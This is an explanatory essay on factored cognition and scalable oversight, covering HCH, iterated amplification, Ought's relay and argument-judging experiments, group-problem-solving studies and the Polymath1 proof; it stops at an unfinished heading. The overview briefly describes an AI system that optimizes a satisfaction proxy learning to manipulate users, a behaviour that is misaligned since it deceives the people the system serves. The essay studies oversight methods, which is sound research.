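# Can decomposed collaborative reasoning exceed what any single contributor could conceive?

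## What the claim is and what would test it

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small sub-tasks and giving each one to somebody who need not know the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, says on its project page *Factored Cognition* that it aims to find out whether difficult problems can be solved by joining contributions from "individual agents who don't know the big picture". The question matters to AI safety because several proposals for supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors assume that many short pieces of work, none of them beyond an ordinary person, can add up to a conclusion that no contributor could have reached alone. This assumption can be tested, because people and AI agents have already divided up work on proofs, puzzles, programs and pictures of galaxies.

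### Why overseers want it to be true

Training a machine-learning system requires a way to score its output. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where the score can come from. A program can tell who won a game of Go. A person can label a photograph or judge whether a simulated car drove well. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or keeping a large computer network secure, are "beyond human scale". They involve more information than one person can take in, and one person cannot judge whether an agent handled them well. Overseers could wait for the results, but a policy's effect on economic growth takes years to appear. In practice they often use a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate the users.

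People can, however, judge a short answer to a narrow question. If overseers could assemble their verdict on an economic plan from thousands of short answers, each simple enough for a person to give or check, they would have a strong answer and some reason to trust it, even if none of them were as capable as the system they supervised. Ought emphasized trust in a May 2018 talk, arguing that such a system could produce a bad outcome only through a sequence of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. Ought considered this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than training on results alone.

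### HCH

The purest form of the idea is a thought experiment in Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and thought it was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

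Whether such a tree accomplishes anything depends on how its members behave. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies form an endless chain and none of them works on the question. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, described a policy that terminates. Hugh answers the question if he can, and otherwise splits it into smaller ones, asks the machine each one and combines the answers. Given a mathematical conjecture, the first Hugh might see that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C. The copy who receives A sees that it would follow from three smaller lemmas. The copy who receives the first of those proves it directly, and the proofs pass back up the tree.

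Suppose a modest finite tree has four levels below the top, and each person in it has 15 minutes, the limit Ought suggested, and can ask ten sub-questions. The full tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people, who together work about 2,780 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. They might be comparing two designs for a city's public transport, an example that Christiano and colleagues sketch. The person at the top asks how the designs compare in usefulness, total cost, risk and so on. Whoever gets the cost question asks about construction, among other things. The person with the construction question asks what comparable projects cost, and the person who looks for those projects sends out a question about each of them. At the bottom, one of 10,000 people spends 15 minutes finding the price of a particular tunnel, and may never learn that anybody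 is choosing between two designs. The person at the top knows the overall question but reads only ten of the 11,110 short answers.

The tunnel question is a self-contained sub-task, meaning that someone can do it well without having seen the larger problem. How well the tree works is limited by how much of the larger problem can be divided into such sub-tasks.

### Amplification and distillation

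The HCH tree is infinitely deep, so nobody can run it, and even the finite tree takes too much work to run for every question. Christiano and colleagues proposed training models to approximate it. Amplification makes a stronger question-answerer by letting a person or model split questions among many copies of a weaker one. Distillation then trains one model to give the amplified group's answers directly and more quickly.

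In their version, a human expert, H, receives a question and asks a sub-question that would help answer it. The current model, X, answers the sub-question. H then asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer to the original question. Because an expert's time is expensive, a second model learns from the transcripts to imitate how H asks sub-questions and combines the answers. This imitator and copies of X work through many more questions without the human, and X learns by ordinary supervised training to produce their final answers in a single step.

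At first X answers at random, so it gives H no useful help. X soon learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use X for simple sub-questions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. The group of H and several copies of X stays modestly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to imitate the group. If every round of imitation is faithful, X ends up behaving like a deep tree of people, though each round takes only as much work as one small group. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* notes that a fast model can match a slow group only where a faster method exists. An HCH tree could play perfect chess by examining every possible line of play, but no trained model could learn to do the same.

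The first experiments, by Christiano and colleagues, were small. They used five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and tracking an item through repeats of the same shuffle. The question of where an item lands after 20 shuffles, for example, can be split into where it lands after 10 and where an item starting from that position lands after another 10. The models learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

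But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of the human. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments therefore "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments did establish that training can follow a good decomposition once somebody supplies it. Some later work strengthens weak supervisors without splitting tasks. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2025) merged the outputs of several weak language models word-piece by word-piece and got better training data for a stronger model. That result is encouraging for pooling weak judgements, but it adds nothing to the 2018 evidence on decomposition.

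### The factored cognition hypothesis

All of this assumes that every question splits into easier sub-questions whose answers settle it, and that the splitting can go on until it reaches questions a smart person can answer in 15 minutes or so. This is the factored cognition hypothesis, in roughly the form that *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives it. It has to hold at every step of difficulty. If the questions at one level do not split into anything easier, amplification may stop improving there, however well it worked lower down. A good split may also exist without the person who holds the question being able to find it. (Debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides after seeing only part of the argument, leaves the finding to the systems.)

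Ought made a similar point in terms of programming. People passing messages up and down a tree can carry out any algorithm, provided the messages can contain pointers to documents too long to send. So if a tree fails, it is because the people in it could not work out the right program through short tasks, not because they could not run it. Ought expected the most trouble from problems on which people normally learn over days, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, or a puzzle that someone gives up on and solves in the shower after a night's sleep. It later tried programming puzzles in its experiments with ten-minute contributions.

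The hypothesis sets much stricter conditions than ordinary crowdsourcing. Contributors to an open online project usually know its goal, and they can read what others have written, choose the part that suits them and return to it later. Ought's design deliberately rules this out. Each question goes to a new person with a short time limit, so nobody builds up an understanding they have not written down. The design does this because a model can learn only from what people write down.

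Christiano and colleagues supported the hypothesis mainly by noting that human organisations often outperform individuals. They expected copies of a model to be easier to organise than people. The copies have no office politics, they can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and ten together need only do 10 per cent better than one for training to progress. The argument seems right, but employees know what their organisation is for, and many stay for years, so the success of organisations is evidence about ordinary collaboration rather than decomposed reasoning.

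In most documented collaborations, the contributors could also see the whole, so their successes are weak evidence about people who cannot. A stall, the point at which more contributions no longer bring a collaboration nearer its goal, is stronger evidence, because isolated contributors would have lacked help that these people had. It still does not settle the question, because HCH would have vastly more contributors than any human project.

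### Four meanings of "exceed"

A group may exceed its best member just by being faster. If everyone in the tree of 11,111 people sends out all ten sub-questions at once, the answer takes 75 minutes of working time, because the tree is five people deep. One person would need a year and a half. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, suspected that HCH could offer at most the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but sooner.

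A group may also combine knowledge that no member had in full. For example, an engineer and a surgeon may each know half of why an implant failed. Human groups can gain a good deal this way. HCH gains less because its members are copies of one person and differ only in what they have read since the question came in. A success that depended on varied backgrounds therefore does not carry over easily to a tree of copies.

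A more ambitious claim is that a group may produce a result that no member held in mind at once. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels, ten queries each and a day per person. Christiano guessed that it was "in the ballpark" of starting with no calculus and arriving at general relativity, though he acknowledged that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. But, as cousin_it replied, a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus, so no single member would understand the theory. The understanding would have to lie in how their notes fitted together, and it is hard to picture what a typical day in the middle of that tree would look like.

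The strongest version of the claim is that a group can reach a key idea that no member could have had even with unlimited time. A key idea is a step without which no combination of known methods solves the problem. Reaching such an idea looks impossible in principle for a tree of copies of one person, such as HCH, because that person, given unlimited time and paper, could play every part in the tree in turn and find whatever the tree finds. If AI systems can have ideas that no human would reach in any amount of time, HCH will not reach them either.

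Oversight needs results that no member held in mind at once, because its purpose is to judge soundly work that is too large for one judge. Speed is welcome, but distillation can supply it. Joining scattered knowledge helps when the evidence fills more documents than one person can read. Whether oversight also needs new key ideas depends on who has to come up with them. If the AI system proposes the idea and the group only has to check it, it is enough that the group can divide the checking. Amplification requires more, because the model learns from the group's answers and so isn't taught any idea the group never reaches. Its supporters have to hope that a person with unlimited time could have any idea that matters, and that very many short contributions can substitute for that time. In 2018, Ought divided the problem in much the same place with two test questions. It asked whether factored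 cognition can recover what a single person can do by working over time and, if so, whether large enough trees exceed every other systematic way of solving problems.

### The best-member baseline

To judge a group's success, we need to know what its best member would have done alone. Psychologists who study small groups have long made this comparison, and the letters-to-numbers problem, which Laughlin, Bonner and Miner described in 2002, suits it well. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and the solvers try to work out the full code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the result in letters, such as F. The solvers then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right. They may also propose the full code.

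Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, gave 90 students this problem, with a limit of ten trials. Thirty worked alone, 30 in pairs and 30 in threes. With a failure counted as 11 trials, individuals averaged 9.67 trials, pairs 8.87 and threes 6.7. Groups have an advantage in this comparison because they are more likely than one person to include somebody good at the task. To account for this, Wiley and Jensen also sorted the solo solvers into sets of three and picked the best from each set. These best individuals averaged 8.5 trials, nearly two more than the students who actually worked in threes. Pairs did no better than the better of two solo solvers, who also averaged 8.87.

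The groups of three seem to have done better partly by avoiding repetition. Only 20 per cent of them proposed a sum that repeated an earlier one, against 60 per cent of the people working alone, though with just ten groups of three in the study this difference was not statistically significant. They also chose more informative sums than the best individuals did. These results are good evidence that a group can outdo its ablest member when everyone sees the whole problem and hears every proposal. Laughlin, Hatch, Silver and Boh tried larger groups in 2006, and according to the British Psychological Society's summary, groups of four or five did no better than groups of three.

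Groups gain less on other tasks. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four had to work out a hidden rule. They matched the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at arriving at correct ones. This is only one experiment, but the result is more encouraging for overseers who check ideas than for a tree that must find them. Stafford describes an experiment closer to factored cognition in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. Some groups watched a video that told them to break a numerical estimate into smaller estimates and compute the answer from those, while others learned only to share their initial guesses. The groups that split the problem came closer to the truth by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who tried the same method alone did not get the same benefit.

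Groups can also make much worse decisions than their combined knowledge would allow. In a hidden-profile experiment, a few people choose among candidates for a job. Some facts go to everyone and others to only one member, and the experimenter arranges them so that the shared facts favour the wrong candidate while all the facts together favour the right one. Members tend to discuss what everybody already knows. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes attached ratings to the traits, so that members would not disagree over which were desirable, and paid people for the best choice. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. A tree of sub-questions would face a similar difficulty, because people can ask only for facts they suspect exist.

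Factored cognition needs a stricter baseline than Wiley and Jensen's, which compared the work of three people with what the best individual did in one person's time. The fair comparison is with what the best single contributor could do alone with the same total time or computing. For the transport question, that means the best of 11,111 people working on it for a year and a half. Hardly any real collaboration has such a control, so we have to examine how the work was done. If one expert planned how to split the problem, that expert already understood the whole, and the case shows only that other people could carry out the parts. We also need to know who had the key idea and how much of the problem that person could see. Another question is whether contributions were checked by somebody who followed the argument or by an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a game score, which doesn't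 require anyone to understand the whole. Finally, if one person had to read and understand everything to write up the result, then one contributor did hold it all in mind.

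## Ought's experiments with ten-minute contributions

Ought tested factored cognition on people in a series of experiments in 2018 and 2019. The first was a relay, suggested by Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper. Each player works on a hard programming problem for ten minutes and then hands it to someone new, until someone solves it.

### The relay

Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the games from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing a program. The site checks their final answers. One of the easier puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought estimated that one of its players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

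The players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The first player saw only the problem, and each later player continued from what earlier players had left. Ought did not tell anyone to split the problem into parts, because it wanted to see what people would come up with. Everybody could read the full problem, so the relay was more lenient than HCH, but on a complicated problem a player could spend the whole turn reading.

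The 103 programmers who volunteered began 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Shortly before the final count, Ought had recorded 281 turns, or about seven ten-minute turns per problem. The average problem therefore got about 70 minutes of work, which is no more than one person might have needed. Most of the 36 failures are weak evidence of what a longer relay could have done.

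On Prize Strings, one of the solved problems, three players built on each other's work and got the answer within half an hour. Seven people made good progress on another problem, Empty Chairs, without finishing it. After 13 turns on A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer was off by only one part in a hundred million, but Project Euler requires an exact answer.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours between them. Their problem, which the blogger gamwe6 (2008) reposted as *Step Numbers*, concerns numbers such as 45656, in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players had to count the numbers of this kind below 10<sup>40</sup> that contain every digit from 0 to 9. There are too many to list, so the program recorded which digits had already appeared. One line of the program wrongly marked the first digit as not having appeared. The error was still there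 when the last player stopped, and it probably explains why the chain failed.

A small test should have exposed the bug. The only ten-digit number that qualifies is 9876543210, and a program with this bug would presumably miss it, since the number's only 9 is its first digit. The test takes seconds to run, but thinking of it requires some understanding of the problem, and finding the faulty line requires understanding the code as well. Each player had ten minutes for all of this, and Ought noted that people who took over from strangers could not be confident that the earlier code was sound.

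Another problem involved prime numbers, and at some point the players realized they needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. One of them later recalled this as a turn that went well. Writing a primality test is self-contained and fits into ten minutes, but somebody who understood the whole problem had to notice that the test was needed and write that down clearly.

The same player remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading them took the full ten minutes. If catching up takes eight minutes, only two are left for new work, and the relay takes five times as long as one person who never has to catch up. That delay is acceptable in HCH, which has an unlimited number of people. But if catching up takes all ten minutes, adding people doesn't help. Notes tend to grow with every turn, so a chain that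 starts with some time for new work can end with none. On one problem, Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, players spent some of their turns just cleaning up the notes and writing out next steps, which seems to be the right response.

Goldhaber and his co-author Owain Evans wrote that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on Project Euler problems. They wrote "probably" because they had not compared the two rigorously. Players might have improved with practice. A small number of people did much of the work, spread over 40 problems. Ought also found that some players could not have solved such problems even alone, so it is hard to attribute a chain's failure to splitting up the work. Goldhaber later said he did not think there was much to conclude about the larger question.

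John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who thinks people are generally bad at splitting problems, gave a harsher account that he heard from a participant. In this account, turns lasted about five minutes (he was not sure of the figure), the notes were mostly useless, and people kept repeating work. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's write-up. The two agree that the notes were messy, but Goldhaber and Evans reported ten-minute turns, did not mention a lone solver, and described people building on each other's work on Prize Strings. Each account could be true of different problems. If the participant was right about even some of the four successes, those successes show what the best member could do in one turn and are not evidence for the relay.

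### From splitting tasks to splitting judgement

Unlike a relay, which has only one thread, HCH branches. Ought tested branching with another program, Mosaic, which showed each participant one question and let them send sub-questions to others. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds per question or sub-question. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with practice and more time, though it suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. It also came to prefer limiting how many characters people could read and write, because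 the 90-second limit made them frantic.

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers to asking them to judge between answers. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting up any interesting task had required enormous trees of subtasks. It adds that if experts or trained models can already give good answers, nobody needs to rebuild those answers from small pieces, and that checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. The change made the test easier in an important way, since the group no longer had to find answers. It is still the relevant test for oversight in which an AI system proposes answers and people check them.

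In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer and could ask further questions. This continued until a judge decided without asking any. The experts could make any argument they liked but could not misquote the review.

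By October 2019 more than 60 people were contributing a total of over 150 hours a week, but Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. In one extreme case, 22 participants worked on 42 sub-questions for more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which is close to how debate works.

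The participants also failed to develop good strategies. Ought had expected these to emerge as people played to win, but the strategies that emerged were mostly specific to the rules of the game and to album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on strategy, "not intermittent time here and there", and that a background in probability and logic helped, so it decided to do this work in house. Ought was testing whether short contributions could replace sustained thought, and it found that working out how to split the problem took sustained thought. This does not refute factored cognition, because a strategy can be taught to any number of people or models once somebody has worked it out. But it suggests that whoever designs the split may be contributing more than anyone in the tree.

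### Judging arguments one step at a time

For its last published experiment, Ought (2020) used a simpler design. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. Quotations from the review supported the claim directly in the shallow version, while in the deeper version they supported sub-claims, which supported the main claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was. At least four people judged every step. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

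The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only a claim could not tell whether it was true. With the deeper arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69 per cent.

That result is weaker than it looks. To turn several judgements of a step into a verdict, the researchers had to choose how much weight to give the most sceptical judges and how high the resulting estimate had to be for the step to pass. They chose both settings after seeing the data. The best settings for the deeper arguments let a single very sceptical judge reject a step. Accuracy fell to 59 and 55 per cent with two other settings that Ought reported. The same kind of tuning produced 55 per cent accuracy with judges who had seen no evidence. People disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought itself called the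 method brittle.

Ought's method caught some bad arguments. Using the 25th percentile of the judgements as a cautious estimate for each step, Ought found that nine false claims had a step rated below 25 per cent, compared with one true claim. One error involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which suggested they were teenagers. The full review made clear that they were in their twenties, but the evidence was scattered through it and the rebuttal could quote only 200 characters of text.

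Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. In fact the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. No sub-claim established that the political statement was the reason for the excitement, and the judges did not notice. The second expert could not point this out, since no quotation could show that evidence was missing. With the settings used to study the errors, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

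The method also rejected 12 true claims, six of which had a related problem in that their evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, Ebert could make it clear over a paragraph that he liked a film without praising it in any single sentence. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12, so better quality control would have fixed some of them.

Ought suggested other improvements, such as letting the second expert explain an objection in words and building larger trees. Whether larger trees would help is the crucial question for HCH, which relies on depth, but the experiment could not answer it. The shallow arguments reached 65 per cent accuracy with their own best settings, and Ought found no clear difference between the two depths, even though some judges of the deeper arguments saw more text. Ought's employees had also chosen the claims,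 under instructions to pick ones that a two-level argument would support well.

Each film review was about a page long, and anybody could have read it in a few minutes. With the deeper arguments, the group made about 32 judgements per claim and still got nearly a third of the claims wrong. Ought deliberately withheld the page as a stand-in for material too long for anyone to read, so efficiency was not the aim. But the experiment contains no case in which the group surpassed a person who could read the whole review.

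Ought hoped to move on to five-level arguments and claims about whole collections of books, but it never published such a test. It ended the evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped forecasters with their reasoning. When Evans (2020) posted *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether this was the final update, what had happened and what it implied for factored cognition. He did not find the results very conclusive. The end of the programme should not count as a negative result. The most likely explanation is that the experiments were slow and expensive and Elicit offered a quicker route to Ought's broader aim of automating open-ended reasoning, but this is a guess.

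### Two cheaper handovers

Handing over a problem is sometimes much easier than it was in the relay. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. He won after a hard game that lasted 62 moves and four months.

People could join the team late and still be useful. Almost nothing matters in chess except the current position, which a strong player can take in at a glance. An earlier mistake may have made the position worse, but it isn't hidden there like a bug in a program. The position doesn't show the team's thinking, but for much of the game Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American player and one of the team's official advisers, maintained a public analysis tree of possible continuations. It summarised much of the team's best thinking, so a newcomer could look up a line of play without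 reading months of discussion.

The summary was quick to read because Krush and others put so much time into it. Krush followed the whole game and suggested the team's surprising tenth move. In the relay, nobody had such a role for longer than ten minutes. The World Team may well have played better than any of its members would have alone, although nobody ran that comparison. Even if it did, the game is an example of open collaboration with a good editor, in which every member could see the entire board.

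A closer parallel to the relay comes from research on how technology evolves. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each student had five trials and then passed on their last two arrangements, with the speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. Over 14 chains, the average speed on the last trial rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible 154 or so. The students also took a test of how well they understood the wheel, in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. Understanding did not improve along the chains, with the first students scoring 4.6 out of 10 and the last 4.5.

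In this case, the chain produced something that its members could not explain. It is less clear whether the chain outdid its best member, because no student was given all 25 trials to do alone.

In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. The wheels did not improve any faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass lies, but most theories covered only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor explored fewer arrangements and learned less about the other. The relay's players constantly wrote each other explanations, and some of these probably misled people too, though Ought did not measure this.

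Other researchers dispute how far people can do without understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a similar experiment in which understanding did increase as the device improved. To separate the effects of copying and understanding, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, ran chains with 900 participants in two experiments. Some adjusted a simulated wheel. Others moved four sliders that obeyed the same physics, without being told about a wheel. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the scores at random among the slider settings, which left nothing to understand. Even this group's scores rose from one person to the next, because people kept what had worked and occasionally found something better by chance.

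The participants who had a pattern to discover scored higher. In the first experiment this was partly luck, since people like to start with symmetrical settings and those happened to be good ones. Saral and colleagues removed that advantage in the second experiment, and a smaller gap remained, mostly among the first three people in each chain. Understanding seems to help, although a chain can make progress without it.

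The score made the wheel easy to hand over. The next person received two arrangements and their speeds, and did not need to know why anyone had chosen those arrangements. If a change made the wheel slower, the next run showed it. In the relay, Project Euler checked only the final answer, so half-finished code came with no indication of whether it was any good. Players could have passed on small tests with known answers, and Ought listed tests for sub-problems among the strategies that seemed to help. Such tests work for programs, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for a claim about a film review, where the judges had only the reasons in front of them.

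## The first Polymath project: a proof built in blog comments

A half-finished proof, like half-finished code, has no score to measure progress. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, suggested that a crowd might still build a proof together through short comments on his blog. He called the experiment the Polymath Project, and mathematicians now call the first attempt Polymath1. Six weeks later the participants had a new proof of an important theorem. Their comments are still online, so anyone can follow the work from the first guesses to the finished argument.

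### Gowers's proposal

The day before, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about open science, had posted a talk predicting that the internet would allow much larger scientific collaborations. Gowers noted that large groups had already tackled some mathematical problems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills hundreds of papers, and the search for large primes on thousands of PCs. But he was interested in the kind of problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", as Nielsen quotes him in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Factored cognition assumes that hard problems do split up, so Gowers was asking a different question.

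He had several reasons for optimism. Solving a problem sometimes takes luck, and a larger group is more likely to get lucky. A group also knows more than one or two people do. Some mathematicians are good at throwing out ideas, while others are better at finding flaws in them or working out the details. A group can have all these advantages even when every member can see the whole problem.

Gowers began with twelve rules and expanded them to fifteen after several days of discussion. Each comment was to be short and clear and to express a single idea, even an incomplete one. Participants were not supposed to go away and calculate on paper, because Gowers wanted everyone's thinking on display. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (Rehmeyer, 2010) reports that he hoped for a solution with "no single individual having to think all that hard". A "super-mathematician", whose brain was spread over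 many people's, would do the hard thinking instead. *‘But this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions’* (Barany, 2010) found that participants treated the ban on private calculation more as a guiding principle than a strict rule. The polymath blog's general rules for later projects ask people only to tell the others if they plan to think offline for a long time.

### A theorem about tic-tac-toe

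Gowers chose the problem of finding a new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem. The theorem is about combinatorial lines, which a tic-tac-toe board can illustrate. If the squares are labelled by row and column, from 11 to 33, each combinatorial line comes from a two-character template with at least one x, such as 2x. Replacing every x with 1, then 2, then 3 gives the squares in the line. The template 2x gives 21, 22 and 23, which form the middle row. The templates 1x, 2x and 3x give the three rows, while x1, x2 and x3 give the columns and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The board therefore has seven combinatorial lines. The other diagonal is not one of them, because no template produces it.

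You can keep at most six squares, or two thirds of the board, without keeping a whole line, because each row must lose at least one square. Removing 11, 22 and 33 breaks all seven lines, so six is possible.

A three-dimensional board has 27 squares, from 111 to 333, and the largest set without a line has 18 of them, which is still two thirds. In four dimensions the largest such set has 52 of 81 squares, or 64 per cent, and in six dimensions 450 of 729, or 62 per cent. By the theorem, this share falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. More exactly, for any density δ above zero, there is a number of dimensions n beyond which every set of at least δ × 3<sup>n</sup> squares contains a combinatorial line. The same holds for boards with any number k of squares to a side. The first hard case is k = 3, since k = 2 follows from a classical theorem of Emanuel Sperner, as noted in Polymath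 (2010), one of the project's two papers.

The theorem matters because it implies several others, including Szemerédi's theorem, which guarantees evenly spaced sequences of any length in every set that contains a positive share of the whole numbers. The two theorems are connected because the results of a template are evenly spaced when read as numbers. For example, the template 1x3 gives 113, 123 and 133. *Gowers's Polymath Experiment* (2009) quotes Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, who had used Szemerédi's theorem in his work with Ben Green on evenly spaced sequences of primes.

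Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the density Hales-Jewett theorem in 1991, so the Polymath1 participants knew it was true. The 1991 proof used ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. It gave no way to calculate how many dimensions are enough for a given density, according to *The Density Hales-Jewett Theorem and Open-Source Mathematics*, a seminar abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, one that avoids such methods and works directly with the combinations of squares. He was fairly sure that one existed because mathematicians had found elementary proofs of closely related theorems.

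The proof did give a bound, though a very weak one. For k = 3, the share that a line-free set can fill is at most a constant divided by the square root of log* n, where log* n is the number of times you have to take the logarithm of n to bring the result below 1. This number grows so slowly that it is only 4 when n is 10<sup>80</sup>.

### From the opening strategy to a proof

Gowers gave the participants 38 brief observations about the problem, according to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project*, and outlined a strategy that he had not managed to make work. The original goal was only to find out whether this strategy could handle k = 3.

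The strategy was to turn lines into triangles. The positions of a string's 1s and 2s determine the whole string, so you can draw a set of strings as a network in which each string links the group of positions that hold its 1s to the group that hold its 2s, and likewise for the other pairs of digits. A combinatorial line then appears as a triangle. Mathematicians had already used the triangle removal lemma to prove the corners theorem, a simpler relative of density Hales-Jewett. But the lemma is useful only if a network contains a good share of all possible links. In this network, two groups can be linked only if they do not overlap, and on a 20-dimensional board fewer than one pair in 300 meets that condition.

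Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February, and nobody commented for seven hours. Then Jozsef Solymosi, of the University of British Columbia, suggested an easier variation of the problem that might clarify the original. Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, commented 15 minutes later, and Tao three minutes after that. Nielsen (2009), in *Update on the polymath project*, counted nearly 300 substantive comments by 9 February.

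Within four days, Tao had started a discussion on his own blog about the largest line-free sets in low dimensions. This side of the project gave maximum sizes of 52 points in four dimensions and 450 in six. A program can quickly confirm that a proposed set contains no line, but it is harder to prove that no larger set exists.

The search for a proof stayed mostly on Gowers's blog and changed direction several times. According to the Polymath wiki, participants opened separate threads on triangle removal, the ways a set can fail to look random, and other possible strategies. They were soon looking for any combinatorial proof, whether or not it used Gowers's approach.

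Their proof uses a density increment, a method that Klaus Roth had pioneered and that Miklós Ajtai and Endre Szemerédi had applied to corners. Suppose that a set fills 30 per cent of an enormous board and contains no line. The participants showed that the set must then be slightly denser, filling perhaps 31 per cent, on some smaller board inside the large one. The same argument applies to the smaller board, and so on. Density cannot exceed 100 per cent, so repeating the argument eventually leads to a contradiction, which means the set must contain a line.

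Each round has two steps. First, a line-free set has to be unusually dense inside some set with a simpler structure. Second, that simpler set can be cut almost entirely into smaller boards, so the original set must be unusually dense on at least one of them. Every round uses up a great many dimensions, which is why the bound is so weak. The wiki includes one outline of a density-increment argument that "ultimately didn't work" and a second that seemed to be right.

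The general method therefore came from the literature, and the participants adapted it to this problem. The adaptation is hard to credit to one person. Gowers recalled posting questions before bed and waking to find answers from the United States. Ryan O'Donnell, a theoretical computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rehmeyer that finding even a small idea or question to contribute took him four or five hours of thought a day. But for some steps, a single person worked something out and then reported it. Barany quotes a comment Gowers wrote on 24 February: "Got it! Details below in an hour's time (after my lecture)."

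Gowers and Tao did most of the work of combining contributions. According to *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011), one of them summarised the thread after every 100 comments and turned loose ideas into mathematical statements. Participants numbered their comments so that others could refer to them, and collected background material and partial results on the wiki. Barany thinks Gowers and Tao's frequent assessments largely solved the problem of making the most productive ideas visible.

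On 10 March Gowers announced he was confident they had a proof. By Nielsen's count, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totaling 170,000 words, in 37 days. The argument worked for every k, which Gowers called "a huge surprise", because in closely related problems the step from k = 3 to k = 4 is much harder. Checking and writing up the results took months more, and the papers appeared under the name D.H.J. Polymath.

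### Could one person have done it?

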